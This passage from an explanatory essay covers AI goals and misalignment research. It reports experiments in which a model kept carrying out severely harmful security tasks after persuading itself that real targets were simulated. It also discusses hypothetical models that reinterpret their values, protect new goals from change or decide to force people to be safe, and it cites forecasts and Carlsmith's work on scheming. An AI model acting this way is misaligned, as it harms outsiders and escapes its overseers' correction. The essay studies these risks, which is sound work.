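A second model, built for internal research, stopped by itself when it recognized the name of a real company. But when the researchers reran that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped if they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the surroundings were real, and never stopped if they inserted one that everything was simulated. Its reasoning therefore controlled its actions, but the task seems to have influenced that reasoning. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it said no in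 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

This model was still concerned for outsiders, but its concern depended on what it believed was real, and pursuing the task biased that belief. In commitment theories such as Cohen and Levesque's, an agent can drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, but that doesn't help if the agent keeps finding reasons to think it can still reach the goal. However, when the researchers told the research model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

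Rerunning parts of a record may exaggerate the problem, because the model starts from a history of harmful actions. Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are hard to apply to real situations, because a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. In a separate comparison, extra training that included rewarding a model for accepting that a task couldn't be done reduced its biased reasoning.

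### Asking what a goal is for

The models in these experiments took their goals as given. A more capable one may ask what its goals mean.

Suppose a model is comparing kettles for a customer. After separating real reviews from fake ones, it looks for the reason it was doing that. Its notes record that it needs to find the best kettle because the customer asked. If it then looks for the reason it does what customers ask, it won't find one in the notes. That reason lies in its weights and nobody has written it down, so the model would have to work it out.

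Training encourages a model to ask the earlier questions, because a model that misunderstands what a subgoal is for wastes effort. Nothing obvious would reliably stop the model from asking the last one. Training also discourages a model from abandoning its task, but only while the model still does so during training. Once it rarely does, this pressure fades, and an unusual situation could overcome what the model has learned.

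It is also hard to predict what the model would conclude. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might decide that those really are its goals. It might decide that "helpful" has only ever meant doing what the text in front of it suggests, which doesn't require any people. Or it might consider what harmlessness would mean if it ran the world, a situation unlike any in its training, and conclude that it should force people to be safe. Reinterpreting a single value could be enough to change the model's goals, without merging several values into a broader one as in value systematization. If the model could remember its conclusions between tasks, one such episode might have a lasting effect, especially if the model then tried to protect its new goal from further change.

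One reason to doubt this is that questioning a goal is usually a poor way to achieve it. A robot told to fetch coffee won't do so if it decides it would rather do something else. But the argument only requires the model to be unsure what its goal means, and finding that out can be useful.

A tendency may also survive any amount of reasoning about it. People who understand why they get thirsty still get thirsty, and following instructions may be just as basic to a language model. An adopted goal can override a basic drive, as it does in hunger strikers, but they still feel hungry, and very few people go on hunger strike.

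A kind model might choose kind goals, as kind people usually do. But it may have no equivalent of people's inborn reactions to others' feelings, which keep working while people reason. Developers might delay the problem by training models not to reason about their deepest goals, or by watching their written reasoning for signs of it. A model might also conclude that it has no overarching goal and doesn't need one.

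Hardly any experiments address the question directly. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes fairly close, with 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly revised themselves. Every model listed honesty, clarity and curiosity among its values in most of its runs, and none developed values that favoured deception or harm. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiments measured what the models said they valued, not how they behaved. Over more than 100 revisions, one model kept the same vocabulary and a judge couldn't tell each new version from the one before. Its values may have been stable because it had changed so little.

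### Six guesses about future models

*What goals will AIs have?* (2025) considers Agent-3, a hypothetical model that can do the work of AI engineers. Developers train it around 2027, largely by rewarding it for results. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely different kinds of goal were to feature prominently in its behaviour. Their estimates add up to more than 100% because several kinds could be prominent at once.

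| What Agent-3 pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would have earned it | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

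The argument that models could learn a distorted version of their written goals is that those goals leave room for interpretation, and training favours convenient interpretations. If a model is told to "always be honest", a looser idea of honesty may help it please its users. A model that often stopped to check whether its work was good for humanity would also finish fewer tasks.

The argument that a model will learn to want reward is that any other goal will sometimes lead to a lower score, and training will then weaken it. But this might happen too rarely to matter, and people are a counterexample, since most of them aren't obsessed with their own pleasure. A model could instead learn to want something that usually accompanied reward, like a simulated mouse that headed for the corner where the cheese had always been. It could also pick up goals from science fiction about AI.

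*What goals will AIs have?* describes an "if-else compromise", in which a model pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. All three forecasters gave this outcome at least an 80% chance. For example, Agent-3 might pursue reward most of the time but obey its written rules whenever they clearly forbid something. Mythos 5 behaved a little like this. It explained away ambiguous evidence but mostly stopped when told plainly that its target was real.

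Each of these guesses depends on the model having something coherent enough to call a goal. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which an agent has a goal and a separate all-purpose ability to pursue it, from a "messy" kind that comes from a tangle of local heuristics and desires. For example, a person may not want a biscuit until he walks past the jar and reaches in without thinking. A bond trader may do better on instinct than by reasoning about every trade, although the same instincts might fail him in another market.

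In a messy agent, values and abilities are hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two men applying for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the tasks. Bob is as strong and clever as Fred, but he will probably be worse at the job because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If AI systems are like Bob, developers can't train them to have a new goal and expect their abilities to serve it equally well.

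Carlsmith expects AI systems around or somewhat above human level to still rely partly on heuristics, because heuristics are quick and work well in familiar surroundings. He also accepts that an agent that can take on any task someone describes must have some reusable ability to reason about means and ends.

The security exercises fit this mixed picture. An agent that purely pursued a goal would not need a reminder that loses half its effect within a few turns. But it would be difficult to explain with local heuristics alone why the models worked for hours towards one outcome, by routes nobody had laid out.

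A mistake in a model's goals could do more harm if the goals are clean than if they are messy. A model with a slightly wrong idea of what outcome to bring about might do almost anything to achieve it, while one with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might only be awkward to deal with. But Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from messiness, since people's goals are messy too and some people still seize power.
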